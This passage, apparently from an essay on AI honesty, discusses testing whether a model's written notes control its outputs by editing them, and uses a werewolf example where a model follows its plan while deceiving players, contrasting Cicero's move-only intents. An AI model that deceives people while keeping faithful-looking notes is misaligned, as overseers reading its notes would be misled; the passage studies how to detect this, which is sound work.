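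Changing a note from "get them to vote for Bob" to "get them to vote for Carol", for example, would show whether the note controls what the model says. But a model that follows its notes can still be dishonest. A werewolf that writes "Carol is innocent" and "get them to vote for Carol", then accuses Carol, is following its plan while deceiving the other players. Cicero's intents contained only moves, so they could not be used to distinguish honesty from following a plan. Notes that record both beliefs and aims can be, provided the model writes down the ones it actually uses.
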